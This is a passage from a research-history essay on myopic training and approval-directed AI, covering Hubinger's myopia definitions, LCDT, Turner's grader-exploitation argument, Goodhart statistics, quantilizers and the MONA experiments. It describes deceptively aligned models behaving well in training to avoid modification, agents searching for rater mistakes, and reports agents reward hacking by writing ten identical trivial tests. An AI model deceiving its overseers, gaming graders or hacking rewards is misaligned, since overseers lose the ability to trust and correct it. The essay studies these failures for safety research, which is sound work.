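Ngo had said that myopic cognition, in which the agent itself ignores later consequences, might be valuable if somebody could specify it. Between 2019 and 2021 Hubinger tried to define it, mainly because it seemed to rule out deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model has its own goal, and behaves well in training so that its developers will leave that goal alone and deploy it. This means giving up something now to get more later, and an agent that never made that trade would have no reason to deceive anyone, however well it could plan. Hubinger was therefore willing to accept the cognition claim while looking for a way to block the motive claim.

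### Caring only about the present

The simplest candidate is an agent with a discount factor (γ) of zero, which values only immediate reward. Here γ describes the agent's own preferences, whereas in Ngo's algebra it described how training assigns credit.

Xu and Hubinger (2021), in *Open Problems with Myopia*, tried this definition on a toy problem. An agent plays a series of episodes, each with its own reward. In any episode it can press a button, which earns it 1 point immediately and costs 10 points in the next episode. They wanted an agent that reliably presses, because one that refrains is giving up reward now for reward later, as a deceptive agent would. An agent that ignores the next episode seems certain to press. But its reward in this episode also depends on what the agent in the previous episode did:

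| | Previous agent pressed | Previous agent refrained |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 1 − 10 = −9 | 1 |
| Refrain | −10 | 0 |

The previous agent has already chosen, so pressing is better by 1 point in either column. But the previous agent ran the same program and faced the same decision. If the agent concludes that its predecessor must have made the same choice it is about to make, the result can only be −9 if both press or 0 if both refrain. It therefore refrains, which benefits its successor even though it doesn't care about its successor. This way of reasoning is called superrationality.

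Uncertainty about time can have the same effect. Suppose the 10-point penalty falls on every agent after step 1,000. An agent that assigns probability p to being past that step expects 1 − 10p points from pressing, so it refrains if p is above 10%. A model that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment is in a similar position, and might act deceptively because the possible gain outweighs the loss.

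In their strangest case, an agent chooses between two buttons. The first ends the run and gives the agent 1 point. The second takes 1 point from the agent and gives its predecessor 10. An agent that already exists should press the first. But it may press the second if it suspects that it is only a simulation its predecessor is running to decide whether to let it exist.

Xu and Hubinger also noted that short-sightedness does not determine an agent's goal. An agent that cares only about the present could, for example, have the goal "do not press the button". Any sequence of actions fits some short-sighted goal, much as Turner had said about rewards. Xu and Hubinger doubted that training would often produce the more worrying goal of doing well in training for its own sake, because that goal seemed more complicated than most objectives developers would train for.

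They suggested a deliberately "dumb" decision theory, under which the agent would never make deals with copies of itself, always believe it knew who and when it was, and never change itself to reason differently. Causal decision theory, which judges an action only by what it causes, has most of these properties. But a causal agent that expects to meet problems like these does better by rewriting itself to accept the deals, so it fails the last requirement. One commenter later argued that ordinary reinforcement learning already pushes agents to cheat their copies, because it reinforces single actions. The commenter still expected long-term values to prevail once an agent had reasoned for long enough.

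### Goals about the output alone

In a 2019 discussion of Demski's attempts to define myopia, Hubinger suggested considering what the agent's goal is about, and not only how far ahead the agent looks. A goal about the state of the world easily leads to long-term planning. A goal about the agent's own experience could lead it to gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. He wanted a goal that depends on the agent's output and ignores the output's effects.

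Another participant pointed out that any goal about the world can technically satisfy this condition, because it can be restated as a goal about outputs by scoring each output on its expected results. Hubinger agreed and said he meant a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

One way to score a sales email is to count how many words differ from a reference email. Another is to estimate how many cars it will sell. Both give every email a number, but only the second requires a forecast of what customers will do. The approval score M(s,a) looks like the first kind because it scores an action, but it is the second kind if Hugh works out his rating by forecasting sales.

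Another commenter explained that "output" has to mean what the program formally returns, not the physical contents of some memory cells. A goal about memory cells is a goal about the world, and an agent might pursue it by tampering with the hardware.

### Matching the overseer or pleasing them

Imitating HCH, the idealized tree of humans consulting one another, seemed to meet Hubinger's requirement. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how close the output is to HCH's, and non-myopic if it chooses by the output's consequences.

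He compared this with training a model to win the approval of a human who has the model's help. The two kinds of training might produce very similar behaviour most of the time. In an invented case where they differ, the overseer would recommend repairing a bridge for £2 million, and the model could suggest either that or a clever-sounding scheme that costs half as much and won't work. If the overseer would rate the repair at 0.8 and the scheme at 0.9, approval training favours the scheme. Imitation training penalises the scheme, as it would the propaganda in Ngo's novel, because the overseer would not have proposed it.

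The difference between imitation and approval grows when the process repeats. With perfect training, imitation leads to HCH, which contains only humans. Approval leads to a tree in which humans alternate with models, and each model maximizes the approval of the part of the tree below it. Showing that HCH is safe requires studying what people do when they consult each other, and showing that the second tree is safe also requires studying what many approval-maximizing models do to the people they advise. Hubinger thought the second tree's safety would be quite difficult to guarantee, because approval directly rewards a model for fooling the human.

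Approval is attractive because people can often recognize a good idea they would never have had. A model limited to what HCH would say can't offer ideas that HCH would have missed. A footnote describes how to recover HCH from approval. The human first works out what they would have done without seeing the model's answer, then rates the answer by how close it comes. This restores the safety of imitation, but presumably gives up the new ideas.

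*Open Problems with Myopia* had to make the same switch from approval to imitation. Its first version used an approval-maximizing agent as its main example and called it safe in theory because a human would approve only safe actions. A commenter objected that this was obviously false. The authors softened the sentence to say that the agent had some desirable safety properties but they would still consider it unsafe. A second commenter then objected that the premise might hold for an agent weaker than a human, but not for one searching with superhuman ability for actions that people will approve. At Hubinger's suggestion, the authors replaced approval with imitation. They now base the claim on a human *taking* only safe actions, and they warn that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe.

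The commenters were right, and their correction matters for approval-directed agents generally. Suppose one in every million possible actions is unsafe but would get Hugh's approval by mistake. Arthur would rarely choose one of these at random, but a search through ten million actions for the highest rating would include about ten of them, and one may well be rated highest.

### An agent that believes it influences nobody

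Deception is hard to define, so Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, looked for a simpler property that rules it out, even if it also rules out some harmless behaviour. Because deceiving someone means influencing their decisions, an LCDT agent chooses as if it could not influence anyone's decisions, including its own later ones.

LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram in which some points are marked as decisions by agents. Before choosing, it cuts the last link in every path from its own choice to another agent's decision, and assumes that the other agent responds instead to a fixed guess about what the LCDT agent was going to do. It then picks the action with the best consequences in the altered diagram. The cuts apply only at the moment of choice, so the agent can still learn how people really respond to it.

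In one test problem for LCDT, an agent predicts a human's choice over several rounds. If the agent gets every early round wrong, the human will copy its answer in the last round. Otherwise, the human will choose at random in that round. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two possible answers, four early rounds worth 1 point each, and a last round worth 20. An agent that predicts honestly gets 4 points and then an even chance of 20 more, or 14 on average. An ordinary causal agent deliberately fails the early rounds because it is then certain to get 20. The LCDT agent doesn't believe that its early answers can affect what the human does at the end, so it predicts honestly in every round.

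In another problem, the agent can't tell whether it is in training, where misbehaving earns 1 point and ends the run, or in deployment, where misbehaving earns 4. The LCDT agent always misbehaves. Its designers want this because misbehavior in training gives them a chance to notice and correct it.

LCDT fails at approval-direction when a human gives the rating. Shimi and Hubinger tested two versions. If a formula computes the approval directly from the action, the agent picks the approved action. If a human looks at the action and rates it, the path from action to rating runs through a human decision, and the agent cuts that path. It then believes that the human will give the same rating whatever it does, so it has no preference among its actions. This prevents the agent from deceiving Hugh, but also from trying to please him. Shimi and Hubinger concede that such an agent "cannot even ask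 a human to open a door for it".

An LCDT agent can still pursue long-term projects. It could start building a factory that will take years to finish, as long as no other agent's decision lies between its choice and the result, and it expects its later selves to carry on with the work. One commenter thought "myopia" was a misleading name for this. The protection against manipulation also depends on correctly marking the agents in the diagram. If the diagram represents a person as a mass of neurons rather than a decision-maker, the LCDT agent will manipulate the neurons.

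Joe Collman used the example of a man flying a kite to raise a deeper problem. An LCDT agent that considers burning the kite knows the kite would be gone, but must also assume that the man's next decision is unaffected, so it predicts that he will steer a kite that no longer exists. Hubinger was willing to accept this, and asked what harm would come of it. Collman suggested that the agent might delete itself to save disk space, since it assumes its future self will act the same either way. More generally, it would accept any amount of harm that reaches people through their decisions in exchange for a tiny gain elsewhere. Hubinger replied that LCDT was only meant to make such behaviour visible in training, where people could correct it.

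Hubinger and Shimi hoped to use LCDT to imitate HCH, a task that doesn't require influencing anyone. Collman objected that an accurate simulation of HCH would probably have to contain agents. The LCDT agent would think that it couldn't influence those parts of its own simulation, and would make bad decisions about how to run it. Hubinger agreed that this was a real concern.

### In what sense is it still short-sighted?

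In November 2021 Hubinger proposed a plan for building safe AI with existing machine learning methods. The first step was to describe a class of myopic agents that was simple and natural, could do everything people want from advanced AI, and would never deceive anyone. He expected this step to be one of the easiest. Researchers would then learn to recognize members of this class, steer a model into it before the model was capable of deception, and keep it there as training continued.

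Yudkowsky thought it was the whole problem. He compared the plan to the fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat, and said the later steps were like discussing what to do once the bell is on. He asked what the AI was supposed to achieve. If it is to design a system of molecular machines, the design has to have specific good effects hours or days later. Yudkowsky argued that this makes the work itself far-sighted, even if whatever produces the design looks short-sighted inside. He thought that was no more relevant than the fact that the transistors have no model of the future.

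Hubinger agreed that the agent would have to reason about the distant future. An agent imitating HCH on this problem would think hard about the machines and what they would do next week, but only to predict what HCH would say.

A critic then asked in what sense an optimizer is still myopic if it reasons well about problems whose solutions lie far in the future. Hubinger answered that it is still non-deceptive, "which is the only sense that we actually care about". The critic replied that an agent that accurately copies a far-sighted process also copies any deception in it. A copy too rough to carry over the deception is probably also too rough to carry over the ability to plan, because both come from the same kind of reasoning. Hubinger's answer was to imitate only a process that wouldn't deceive, such as HCH. Running HCH itself would take far too many humans, so imitation is meant to make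 a trustworthy process practical.

Another critic distinguished several properties that had all been called "myopic". Developers can train an agent only on its current task while its objective, behaviour, thinking and values all concern the distant future. The critic argued that each of these tends to lead to the next. An agent that succeeds at far-reaching tasks will by default think about far-reaching consequences, and one that thinks about them will by default come to pursue some of them. Hubinger accepted that this could happen by default, but not that it had to.

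Ngo asked why a model trained to imitate HCH wouldn't acquire HCH's long-term goals, which seemed more natural to learn than the goal of imitating. Hubinger conceded that training on imitation alone would most likely produce a model with some other goal that happened to fit the training data. His later steps were supposed to prevent this, but he had only sketched them.

Hubinger's distinction makes sense, because a historian can work out which bridge a general would have bombed without wanting to bomb it. Hubinger also said that an approval-directed agent shares part of the benefit, since its goal is also about its actions and gives it no reason to seize computers to improve its score. He thought its main problem was that human approval isn't a very good thing to optimize. An agent could reason about consequences without being motivated by them, but that doesn't show that training would produce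 such an agent.

### An observation that would separate the two

Xu and Hubinger mention a case that could serve as a test. A short-sighted imitator would never give someone a simple plan just because a person following a simple plan is easier to imitate later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to match what a person would say today and again tomorrow:

| Answer today | Match today | Match tomorrow | Total |
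|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Simple plan | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

An experimenter can first ask the model to predict tomorrow's match after each answer, to check that it understands the consequences, and then see which answer it gives. If the model correctly predicts that the simple plan would bring more reward tomorrow but still gives the full plan, it is reasoning about that consequence without being influenced by it. Repeating the test with larger and larger rewards tomorrow would make the result more convincing, because a model that gives even slight weight to tomorrow's reward should switch to the simple plan at some point.

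Ngo's worry that the model has taken on HCH's goals needs a different test. Suppose the model has learned that a bridge is about to collapse, and knows that the people in HCH would think it is safe. A short-sighted model that purely imitates HCH sends the driver across, because HCH would, while a model that shares HCH's concern for the driver recommends the detour. The imitator's answer is worse, so developers who want the best results would be tempted to train the imitation away.

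Both tests can mislead. A superrational agent might give the simple plan even though it cares only about today, because it hopes yesterday's copy did the same for it. A deceptive agent might give the full plan because it suspects a test. Hubinger thought rewarding the right behaviour would probably not be enough to produce myopia. He wanted overseers to examine how a model reaches its decisions, which requires evidence from inside the network.

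### Whether hard problems require a search for outcomes

Yudkowsky's reply to Hubinger assumed that anything capable of hard, far-reaching work must contain a search for outcomes. Shah and Yudkowsky (2022) debated this assumption and its implications in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, mostly in written chats from November 2021. Shah summarized the argument Yudkowsky had made to Ngo. A plan that changes the world has to survive obstacles, and the simplest way to produce one is to forecast what might happen, notice what could go wrong and look for ways around it. A long list of shallow rules would go off course quickly.

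Shah strongly agreed with this. But he expected such reasoning to develop gradually, as rules of thumb became less shallow, and thought that Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

Yudkowsky applied the argument to a language model that only predicts text, much as Soares had argued about predicting a person. To predict what a scientist will write about a new problem, the model must learn something that does science. Human scientists do this by forming hypotheses, finding where they fail and changing them until they work, which is itself a goal-directed search. He allowed that there might be another way to make the same predictions, but nobody had described one to him.

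Shah then asked why human scientists don't try to take over the world to do the best possible science. Scientists pursue prediction as a step towards something else, so we can infer little about a mind's final goal from the fact that it searches for good predictions. Yudkowsky first answered that most people aren't intelligent enough to have that option. He also described how training could produce a final goal other than prediction. The model might have some unrelated aim and predict well only while it expected someone to check. Or it might have dozens of small drives that add up to good prediction in training but to something else when the model becomes more capable.

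Shah still thought the argument was circular, because when he asked why the system's goal would be bad, he kept hearing how dangerous a capable system with a bad goal would be. Soares nearly agreed with him about where the difficulty lies. He thought the hard part was aiming the optimizer, and said he would consider the problem mostly solved if someone handed him a powerful optimizer that only produced plans for reaching a given goal and remained open to correction.

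Soares also commented on an idea close to Christiano's 2014 answer, that an agent could do what a human would want at every step of its thinking. He thought someone with enough mastery of how minds work might be able to achieve this, but he didn't expect it in practice, because ordinary training on many kinds of task keeps rewarding patterns of thought organized around a goal.

Ngo questioned whether "consequentialism" was precise enough to support any of these predictions. He compared Yudkowsky's claims about what followed from the theory to the investor George Soros claiming that something followed from reflexivity, Soros's account of how beliefs and markets affect each other. Ngo asked for predictions made in advance, to help him tell whether the idea was precise or only a suggestive metaphor. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong standard. He said that predicting an unknown planet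 could justify trusting Newton's theory of gravity, but that for an idea like probability theory, the useful question is whether a particular system comes close to fitting it. Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the idea made sense. Another participant in the wider debate knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky meant, which made it hard to check whether two people were discussing the same thing.

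Ngo's complaint seems fair when applied to the strong claim that *any* system producing far-reaching results must be a consequentialist in a sense that makes it dangerous. The weaker claim, that planning well involves comparing possible outcomes, doesn't need a precise theory, and Shah and Hubinger both accepted it.

In February 2022 Yudkowsky returned to Shah's unanswered question about why the goal would be bad and gave two reasons. First, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who build Moon rockets instead. Second, the goal would be bad even if training gave the agent exactly the goal in the data. Human ratings contain systematic mistakes, so an agent that learns exactly what produces high ratings will learn that deceiving the raters is one way to get them.

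## 2022: The objection that an agent aimed at ratings searches for the rater's mistakes

Later in 2022, Alex Turner made a general argument similar to Yudkowsky's second reason and listed approval-directed agents among the designs it rules out.

Turner considered designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. They build a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they succeed in making the actor care about high scores. The grader would badly overestimate some plans that produce no diamonds, and in a large enough set of plans, some of these may score highest of all. The actor has no reason to prefer plans that produce real diamonds. He concluded that such an actor is searching for inputs that fool the grader, whatever the designers wanted the grader to measure.

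The actor only has to find a plan that the rater would overrate, which requires no tampering. In one of Turner's examples, a plan's score is the rating Albert Einstein would give it after thinking about it for a while, and Einstein need not be alive. Having Hugh judge plans by his present values therefore doesn't solve this problem. That rules out plans that would change his mind later, such as "brainwash the human", but a misleading plan can still fool him as he is now.

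### Two children

Turner imagined a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing things that she would *judge* to be working hard and behaving well. Turner called the first child value-child and the second evaluation-child. They might act alike on most days. But if the mother would mistake an hour of copying out notes for an hour of study, evaluation-child copies out notes, because her judgement is all he wants, while value-child studies.

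Value-child still makes plans and compares them. In Turner's story, value-child's friends are talking about a video game before class, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream through mathematics. He asks one of them about a homework problem as an excuse to walk away. He chooses this plan because he expects it to lead to more work, not because he searched for the plan he would rate most highly. Turner therefore did not object to planning itself, which is the subject of the cognition claim.

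A reader pointed out that value-child can also make terrible mistakes. He might read some popular neuroscience, decide that brain surgery would make him more hard-working, and ask a friend to operate. Turner agreed, but argued that value-child makes such mistakes by accident and would rather avoid them, whereas evaluation-child benefits from finding them.

Turner objected to agents that aim at ratings, not to the use of ratings in training. If designers reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, each reward strengthens whatever thinking led the robot there. The robot may end up aiming at diamonds, rewards or something else, even though rewards shaped it in every case. The agent in Christiano's 2014 essay aims at ratings by definition, because it picks the action with the highest expected rating, so Turner's argument applies to it directly. The argument applies to a system trained on approval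 only if that system has come to aim at approval, and a language model trained on human ratings may not have.

Turner thought an approval-directed agent would be more dangerous the more actions it could choose from. Such an agent searches over single actions rather than whole plans. With 100 possible actions at each of ten steps, Hugh has 100 actions to rate at a time, but there are 10²⁰ ten-step plans. Turner expected the problem to be "pretty tame" if the set of actions is small. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expected the set to include some "seriously adversarial actions" that a smart agent would find and exploit. Even a 200-word text with only two reasonable choices for each word has about 10⁶⁰ versions.

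He was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor. He allowed for trivial exceptions, such as a grader that gives a score of 1 to one exact plan and 0 to everything else. Nothing can fool that grader, but whoever wrote it must already have known the plan.

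This objection was more pessimistic than some earlier opinions. In 2020 Turner himself had thought that an agent rated on each action probably wouldn't seek power over a long period. In an even earlier discussion, one participant wrote that errors in predicting approval "almost certainly don't produce a policy adversarial to human interests". They reasoned that seeking power takes very specific behaviour, which maximizing a reward reliably produces but which is otherwise extremely rare.

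A large search will probably find Hugh's mistakes even if they are rare, as with the one-in-a-million unsafe actions he would approve by mistake. The earlier opinions may still be right about power, because the search finds whatever Hugh overrates most, and that could easily be a flattering report that gives the agent no power.

### Whether caring about the real thing is any safer

Shah thought Turner's argument was important for any design that searches a large space of plans, but he asked what the alternative was. Trying to give a child the right values can also go wrong. The mother might get a son who values difficult challenges and enrols in ever harder courses while his grades fall. Designers who reward a robot for pictures of diamonds, mistaking them for real ones, may get a robot that wants pictures. In either case, a powerful search is then aimed at something slightly different from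 what people wanted.

Shah also saw an advantage in aiming at ratings, because the overseer can leave questions open. If Hugh doesn't know whether he prefers diamonds or sapphires, he can give the highest rating to a plan that helps him decide.

It was also hard to say which agents aim at ratings. Turner sketched a program that values diamonds, whose agent keeps modifying its plan as long as the predicted number of diamonds goes up. Shah thought this looked like an agent maximizing the output of its own diamond counter. Turner answered that training history matters, because an agent rewarded for high scores would have learned to think of plans such as studying the grader's code, while one rewarded for diamonds would have learned to think of plans about diamonds. But he admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact distinction.

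One case is clear even without a definition. If the grader would count a picture of a diamond as a diamond, and pictures are easier to make, an agent that knows this will make pictures if it wants high scores but not if it wants diamonds. Turner is right that aiming at ratings gives an agent a reason to look for such errors, but Shah is also right that this alone doesn't make the alternative safer, because that depends on how accurately training can instil the values people want.

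### How the error grows with the search

The damage depends on how many options the agent compares and on what Hugh's errors are like. Suppose an option's rating is its true value plus an error:

rating = V + X

V and X are independent, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent draws N options at random and takes the one with the highest rating. Errors average 0 across all options, but the error of the option the agent takes is positive on average, because a large positive error makes an option more likely to have the highest rating.

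If V and X both follow the normal distribution, so do the ratings, with a standard deviation of √2. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 averages 1.54 for N = 10, 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 4.86 for N = 1,000,000, so the highest rating averages √2 times these figures. Value and error vary equally, so on average half of that rating is error.

Now suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under the normal distribution. The table uses a standard example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Far from the average, an error ten times as large is about a thousand times as rare.

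| Options tried | Normal errors: winner's error | Normal errors: winner's true value | Heavy-tailed errors: winner's error | Heavy-tailed errors: winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 7.67 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 80.7 | 0.06 |

With normal errors, a longer search finds options that Hugh overrates more and more, but the options also keep getting better. With heavy-tailed errors, the highest-rated of ten options is a good choice, but the highest-rated of a million is hardly better than a random one. Extreme errors are so much more common than extreme values in this case that the highest rating is almost always a mistake. The result in this example is only mediocre. For it to be disastrous, the options that Hugh overrates most would also have to be harmful, which is plausible if the agent is hiding something from him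 but doesn't follow from the mathematics.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. If errors are independent of value and extreme ones are rare enough, selecting for ever higher ratings raises true value without limit. If errors have much heavier tails than value, such selection eventually gains nothing. The three then examined reward models, neural networks that predict human ratings and take Hugh's place in much of today's training. One such model's ratings of 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. When they searched for strings of text that the model would rate very highly, they found only modest ratings, though they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

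That would be reassuring if errors were independent of value, but Kwa and colleagues thought they probably aren't. Suppose Hugh judges very good and very bad options perfectly, but his errors on options within one standard deviation of the average are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. In a long enough search, nearly all of the highest ratings then go to middling options, and the average true value of the top-rated option never rises above about 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training with human ratings, describes a worse pattern that is common in practice, in which the reward model's score keeps rising during training while the actual quality of the answers eventually falls.

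A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can happen. A model gives one of three answers, and the learned rating partly rewards a superficial feature:

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Trick | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The rating puts the two common answers in the right order, so it looks informative. A random answer has an average quality of 0.74. Picking the highest-rated of four raises the average to 0.84, because the four usually include a good answer and no trick. Picking the highest-rated of 100 lowers the average to 0.47, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of them is the trick.

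Ryan Carey's doubt about Christiano's crater argument rests on the same distinction. He accepted the argument for a machine that samples from roughly the range of things people do, but not for one that optimizes. In the example, using the same rating with the same model is safe on four samples but harmful on a hundred.

### Smaller choices and better overseers

Approval-direction already limits the search by having Hugh rate one action at a time. In the example of ten steps with 100 options each, the agent compares 1,000 options in total, rather than 10²⁰ possible sequences. As a result, it cannot take a step whose value Hugh doesn't see when he considers it, such as fitting Ngo's rocket bolt. To keep each choice small, the designers must also either give up actions such as writing a whole email or program, or find an overseer who can judge a text one word at a time. Myopic training doesn't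 protect against a trick that fits into a single action, because the agent gets the rating for it immediately.

A second reply is to make the overseer more capable than whatever generates the options. One participant in the earlier discussion thought an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent might be enough, provided the agent can't hide information, because the overseer can notice mistakes and correct them as they occur. How much this helps depends on how the errors are distributed. If a better overseer halves every error in the table, the true value of the top-rated of a million options rises from 3.44 to 4.35 with normal errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it rises only from 0.06 to about 0.12, and the error in that option's rating is still about 40. In the heavy-tailed case, an agent could cancel the improvement by trying eight times as many options.

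Using a more capable overseer also takes time, and the agent can't use any idea that the overseer can't follow. Having Hugh approve the agent's internal steps, as Christiano proposed in 2014, might also stop the agent from searching for his mistakes.

Designers can also allow for errors they can't remove. When a system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest learned rating, that rating may be accurate only for typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proposes subtracting a penalty when the rating is uncertain. In the three-answer example, a penalty of 0.03 on the rare trick would give the good answer the highest score again. The same penalty would also lower the score of a brilliant answer that looked equally unfamiliar.

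### Choosing at random from the best few

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a different way to limit the search, the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a person might take. It ranks them by rating and picks at random from the top fraction q, so with q = 0.1 it picks from the best-rated 10%.

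The quantilizer has a guarantee that doesn't depend on the quality of the ratings. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions outside the top fraction have a probability of zero. The actions inside it together had probability q and now have probability 1, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. (An action on the boundary gains less.) For every action, then:

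Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let c(a) be the harm that an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

If people acting normally would cause a disaster once in a million actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause one at most once in 10,000 actions. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action is among the best-rated 1%. If q is one in a million, the limit rises to one disaster per action, so it guarantees nothing.

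*Explained simply quantilizers* points out that drawing N actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best is simpler than quantilizing and almost as good. An action a can be chosen only if it is drawn at least once, which has a probability of at most N × D(a), where D(a) is its probability under the trusted distribution. Expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the trusted distribution. Taking the best of ten has the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, while taking the best of a million allows up to a million times the trusted distribution's expected harm. Taylor also proved that the quantilizer's guarantee is the best available to designers who know nothing about the harm except a limit on its average under the trusted distribution.

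The same inequality limits the benefits. If one human attempt in a billion would produce a working design for some new machine, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces one at most once in ten million attempts. In the earlier model of value and error, whether a quantilizer does better than picking the highest-rated option depends on how the rating errors are distributed. With normal errors, a random pick from the top-rated 1% has an average true value of about 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the highest-rated of a million options. With heavy-tailed errors, where a few errors are enormous, the random pick averages about 1.2, compared with 0.06.

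Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car earned reward for being far to the right, though its real task was to drive to the finish line. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, though it was supposed to stay up and move. In a pinball game, a player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better at the real tasks.

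The quantilizers clearly beat simple imitation of human players only on the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse on the other two. Carey also showed that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the reward can *underestimate* an action. Without that limit, a quantilizer may avoid the actions that matter most, and imitation is safer.

Long tasks are a harder problem for approval-directed agents. If an agent picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The whole sequence may be something no person would ever do, even though each step looks like something a person would do. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to decisions with many steps and gives a reasonably fast algorithm. But a limit on whole sequences requires the agent to choose each action as part of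 a longer plan, which approval-direction was supposed to avoid. Rating single actions keeps each search small, but the quantilizer's guarantee then weakens with every step.

The designers also need a distribution they can trust. If they train a model to predict what Hugh would do, a very good model may assign almost all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer little to choose between. With a less accurate model, the alternatives may reflect the model's errors more than Hugh's possible actions. The guarantee would still limit harm to 1/q times what the model would cause by itself, but the designers would have no grounds to call the model's own level of harm safe.

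## 2025 to 2026: Experiments with short-sighted training and far-sighted approval

Rating actions one at a time keeps each search small, but a harmful plan can still spread over several actions. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether short-sighted training stops an agent from learning such plans. They built small tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning finds a way to cheat, then trained other agents on the same feedback without passing credit back from later steps. Those agents didn't learn to cheat. When the researchers instead calculated approval by playing an action forward to its result, the cheating came back. Rohin Shah, who had defended approval against Ngo in 2020, was the paper's senior author.

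MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score through a strategy its designers would not want. The strategy includes at least two steps that work only together. A step ends when the agent gets a reward or a response it could react to, so a chatbot's whole reply is one step, however long.

MONA does not help Hugh recognize a bad plan. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that people understand to the area under a spotlight. Much oversight research is meant to widen the spotlight, while MONA is meant to keep the agent inside it by never rewarding a plan for results the overseer didn't foresee.

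### What each kind of training rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action aᵢ that maximizes its reward now plus its discounted later rewards:

r(sᵢ,aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁,aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂,aᵢ₊₂) + …

MONA drops everything after the first term and adds the overseer's opinion:

rᴵ(sᵢ,aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ,aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's future prospects. Together they serve as M(s,a). Hugh can take weeks over his estimate, and the agent can explain its reasons to him first, but he must not look at what the action led to.

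Farquhar and colleagues proved a theorem about what each agent has an incentive to control. They drew a diagram with arrows from each action to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the choice of that action.

| What the action can affect | Ordinary agent has an incentive to control it | MONA agent has an incentive to control it |
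|---|---|---|
| The state the action directly produces | Yes | Yes |
| The reward and approval for this action | Yes | Yes |
| Later states | Yes | No |
| Later rewards | Yes | No |

The proof follows from the diagram. An action changes the next state, which changes the one after it, and an ordinary agent collects a reward at each state. The diagram for a MONA agent has the same arrows, but the later rewards they lead to don't count toward the agent's objective.

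In the second row of the table, a MONA agent still has an incentive to make its action look better to Hugh than it is. The theorem also describes a perfect maximizer of the training objective, but a trained network may have learned something else. Ngo pointed out this gap between myopic training and myopic cognition.

The design resembles two responses Christiano considered to his example of the robot with the false memory: training the memory without any signal from later steps, and having Hugh rate what the robot stores. MONA does both, so the agent still has a reason to prepare for later steps when Hugh sees why that is useful.

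### Writing the tests and then the program

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. This imitates a future in which people rely on an AI to help define what counts as success. A second copy of the model graded the tests. Each test got 1 point if it was both valid and correct, and 0.3 if it was only one of those. The grades did not depend on whether the tests covered the problem. The program's score was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

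Gemini was already too good at such problems for training to improve it, so the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. They then trained ten agents each way, with different random seeds.

After about 500 training steps, the agents with ordinary training were cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list, one wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting also saved eight characters, worth 0.016 points. A MONA agent sorted the list. On average, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the reward they trained on, but lower on good tests that the researchers had held back.

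An invented example shows how large the two incentives are. Test quality counts for a tenth as much as the program. Leaving aside the penalty for length, suppose one thorough test in ten contains a mistake.

| Tests written | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Total, which ordinary training rewards | Score that MONA uses for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten thorough tests, one of them wrong | 0.093 | 0.7 | 0.793 | 0.093 |
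| The same easy test ten times | 0.100 | 1.0 | 1.100 | 0.100 |

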